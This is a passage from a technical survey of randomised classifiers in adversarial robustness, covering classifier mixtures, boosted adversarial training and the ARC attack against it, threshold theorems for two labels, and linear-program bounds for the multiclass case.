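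Meunier and colleagues also give an algorithm for mixing a fixed set of classifiers. At each step it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures how often each classifier errs under it, and lowers the weights of those that err most. For $L$ classifiers and $T$ steps, the adversarial risk on the training data comes within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the best possible, plus an error term for imperfect attacks. With four classifiers and 1,600 steps, $2\sqrt{L/T}$ is 0.1. However, finding the best attack is usually NP-hard.

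Mixtures of networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of 8/255 per pixel value were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training alternated between updating the networks and updating the mixture weights, and took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) avoids the search for a best attack by limiting the game to a finite list of known attacks and defences. Linear programming can then solve the game from a table of results in polynomial time. The solution is optimal only against the attacks on the list.

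### Boosted adversarial training and the attack on it

Pinot and colleagues built a defence called *boosted adversarial training* (BAT) on their 2020 theorem. They train one network on attacked images in the usual way, generate attacks against it, and train a second network on those attacked images. In the reported results, each prediction used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The attack was PGD with 100 steps, adapted to maximise the average loss of the two networks, and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

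| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| BAT | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The theorem does not explain these gains, since PGD is not penalised for moving an image. The figure of 0.55 also looks too high. Suppose the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained one in the table. An attacker who ignores the second network can then fool the first on 58% of images. The mixture is right at most 20% of the time on those images, so its overall accuracy is at most 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.536. The adapted attack, which took both networks into account, therefore appears to have done less damage than an ordinary attack on the first network alone would have.

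In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that an attack can overestimate the robustness of a random classifier if it follows the gradient of the average loss. This is a sensible way to attack noise, but it can fail badly against a random choice between a few distinct classifiers. Suppose an image lies 0.9 from each of two straight decision boundaries, which are perpendicular to each other, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. A step of length 1 directly towards either boundary fools one classifier, which halves the accuracy of a fair coin toss between the two. The average gradient points midway between these two directions, so a step of the same length along it moves only 0.71 towards each boundary and fools neither classifier. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack stops moving. Training methods that push the classifiers' gradients apart can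 therefore raise measured robustness without raising actual robustness.

The ARC attack takes the classifiers in the mixture one at a time, starting with the most probable. For each one, it finds the most effective direction of attack and adds just enough of it to the current perturbation to fool that classifier. It keeps the change if the mixture's average accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, ARC provably finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists, provided that every classifier labels the original input correctly. The adapted PGD attack has no such guarantee.

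In tests on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures, BAT was about 15 percentage points more accurate than a single adversarially trained network under the adapted PGD attack. Under the ARC attack, it was less accurate than the single network on all five. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) also finds existing attacks poorly suited to mixtures and proposes another, with guarantees for binary linear classifiers.

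The 2023 theory of Dbouk and Shanbhag explains why BAT was unpromising. Its second network was not trained against attacks on itself, and they put its adversarial risk at 1. This lowers the ceiling in the calculation above from 0.536 to about 0.45. A mixture of such unequal networks beats the better one only if $s$ is very large. But $s$ is kept small because attacks that fool one network often also fool another.

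They then designed a training method, BARRE, that aims for members of similar strength. Its mixtures were about as robust as adversarial training and as MRBoost, a deterministic ensemble that runs all its members for every prediction. So the benefit they report is mainly that the mixtures need a fraction of the computation, since a mixture runs only one network per prediction.

### With two labels, a threshold does as well

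For two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove in 2023 that some deterministic classifier matches or beats any given randomised one. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let $m_1(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier answers 1. For a threshold $a$ between 0 and 1, define the deterministic classifier

$$h^a(x) = 1 \text{ if } m_1(x) > a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The theorem states that

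$$\mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(m; \alpha) \ \ge\ \int_0^1 \mathcal{R}^{\mathrm{adv}}(h^a; \alpha)\, da.$$

To see why, suppose the attacker can raise $m_1$ to at most 0.6 on an image with label 0. The randomised classifier's loss under attack is then 0.6. The attacker can fool $h^a$ only if its threshold is below 0.6, as 60% of thresholds are. The same argument works for images with label 1, using the lowest value of $m_1$ instead of the highest. Averaging over images and thresholds gives the theorem. Since the average adversarial risk of the threshold classifiers is no higher than that of $m$, at least one of them has a risk no higher than that of $m$. The average equals the risk of $m$ for mixtures of finitely many classifiers and for noise with a density, such as Gaussian noise.

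The coin toss between the two lines has two threshold classifiers. One labels a point "+" if either line does, and has adversarial risk 1/2. The other labels a point "+" only if both lines do, and has adversarial risk 0, because the attacker can never move a "−" point above both lines. The average of these risks is 1/4, which is the adversarial risk of the coin toss. The second classifier is the best deterministic one, but its "+" region is a wedge, which no single straight line can produce.

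Whether randomness helps therefore depends on which deterministic classifiers the defender may use. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that mixing finitely many classifiers from a class gives no advantage over that class if it is closed under unions and intersections. A class is closed in this sense if, for any two of its classifiers, it also contains the classifier that outputs 1 where either does and the classifier that outputs 1 where both do. The class of all classifiers has this property, but linear classifiers do not, and networks of a fixed size generally do not either.

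The class that Pinot and colleagues studied in 2020 is also closed in this way, because the larger and the smaller of two continuous functions are continuous. The advantage of mixtures in their theorem must therefore come from the penalty on the attacker for changing the image. The threshold argument works because the perturbation that raises $m_1$ most is the best attack at every threshold, which is no longer true with a penalty. Suppose the probability of error is 0.4 at the original image and 0.6 at the worst nearby one, and the penalty for moving between them is 0.3. Against the randomised classifier, the attacker keeps the original image and gains 0.4. Against the threshold classifiers, the attacker moves only when this turns a correct classification into an error, and gains 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54 on average.

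For noise injection, the threshold classifiers resemble randomised smoothing with a threshold other than one half. The theorem does not guarantee that one half is a good threshold, so the defender has to find the right one from data. Suppose half of the images have label 0 and an attacker can raise $m_1$ to at most 0.6 on each of them, while the rest have label 1 and an attacker can lower $m_1$ to no less than 0.9. The randomised classifier has adversarial risk 0.35. The risk is 0.5 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0 with a threshold of 0.7.

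The deterministic classifier also takes more computation than the random one. Thresholding a mixture of $M$ networks generally requires running all $M$, and thresholding a classifier with noise injection requires many noisy passes, as randomised smoothing does.

### Three or more labels

The threshold argument fails with three labels, because the output is no longer a single number that one perturbation can push to its worst value. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work by García Trillos and co-authors. Three equally likely points each have a different label, and the attacker can move any two of them, but not all three, to the same position. Any deterministic classifier can protect at most one point, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier that picks each of the two possible labels with probability 1/2 wherever two points can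 meet has adversarial risk 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extend this to any finite set of data points. Let $\omega_i$ be the share of the data at point $i$, and $q_i$ the probability of a right answer there under the worst attack. If an attacker can bring a group $e$ of points with different labels to one position, the probabilities of their labels at that position add up to at most 1. The best accuracy under attack is therefore the largest value of

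$$\sum_i \omega_i q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in e} q_i \le 1 \ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

Any values that satisfy these constraints can be achieved by assigning each label, at each position, the largest $q_i$ among the points with that label that could reach that position. The problem is a linear program for a randomised classifier, where $q_i can take any value from 0 to 1$. A deterministic classifier restricts $q_i$ to 0 or 1, which makes the problem *set packing*, a standard combinatorial problem that is generally hard.

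The table gives the lowest adversarial risk in three cases. In each, all points are equally likely and have different labels.

| Data | Deterministic | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, any two can meet but not all three | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 points in a ring, each can meet only its two neighbours | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| $K$ points, any two can meet but no three | $1 - 1/K$ | 1/2 |

The last case arises when the points are the $K$ unit vectors along the coordinate axes and the $\ell_2$ budget is $1/\sqrt{2}$. With ten labels, the best deterministic classifier has adversarial risk 0.9. As $K$ grows, the advantage of randomness approaches 1/2.

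However, randomness can at most halve the adversarial risk. Always reporting a randomised classifier's most probable label gives a deterministic classifier. An attack can make this label wrong only if it can raise the randomised classifier's probability of error to at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, the share of examples where this is possible is at most twice the adversarial risk. If the best randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.05, some deterministic classifier has a risk of at most 0.10. The advantage of randomness can approach 1/2 only on data where every classifier does badly under attack.

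Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also identify which arrangements of points make an advantage possible. Draw a line between any two points with different labels that the attacker can bring together. Randomness can help, for some choice of the shares $\omega_i$, if and only if at least one of the following is true:

- Some group of points can all meet in pairs but not all at once, as in the first example.
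- The drawing contains a ring of five, seven or any larger odd number of points with no other lines between them, as in the second example, or the reverse pattern, with lines exactly where such a ring has none.

Neither is possible with two labels, which agrees with the threshold theorem. The first is impossible against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because the positions each point can reach form a box, and boxes always share a common point if every two of them overlap. For given shares, deciding whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient test is unlikely to exist.

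None of this implies that randomised classifiers have a large advantage on photographs. If no two points with different labels can be perturbed to the same point, some deterministic classifier has adversarial risk 0 on them. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, two CIFAR-10 images can be perturbed to the same point only if they are near-copies, so this can happen for few pairs of training images with different labels. The same may not hold for the unknown distribution the images come from, but this suggests that the main difficulty is learning a robust classifier rather than a shortage of robust deterministic ones.

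### Lower bounds for every classifier

The linear program also gives a limit that no classifier can beat, whatever its architecture or training. We can prove such a limit by finding an attack strategy that works against all classifiers. In the ring of five, the attacker moves half of the data at each point to one of its two meeting places and half to the other. Every meeting place then holds equal amounts of data with two different labels, so any classifier, random or not, errs at least half the time.

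These limits apply to the 0/1 loss, but most networks train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln v$, where $v$ is the score of the correct label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the corresponding limits for a wide range of convex losses, including cross-entropy. For a finite data set, the limit is the solution of a finite convex optimisation problem. With many labels there are many constraints, but keeping only those for small groups of labels still gives a valid, if weaker, limit.

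Suppose two points with different labels hold 90% and 10% of the data, and the attacker can bring them together. The lowest possible adversarial risk is 0.1, which a classifier achieves by predicting the larger point's label where the points meet. Since $-\ln v$ is never less than $1 - v$, 0.1 is also a valid but weak lower bound for the cross-entropy loss. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.325, achieved by a classifier that gives the two labels scores of 0.9 and 0.1 where the points meet. García Trillos and García Trillos likewise obtained tighter lower bounds in their numerical experiments by using the cross-entropy loss directly.

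The best scores for cross-entropy thus lie strictly between 0 and 1 even with two labels, but this does not justify choosing the label at random. In the example, drawing the label with the scores as probabilities gives an adversarial risk of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, while always choosing the label with the higher score gives 0.1.
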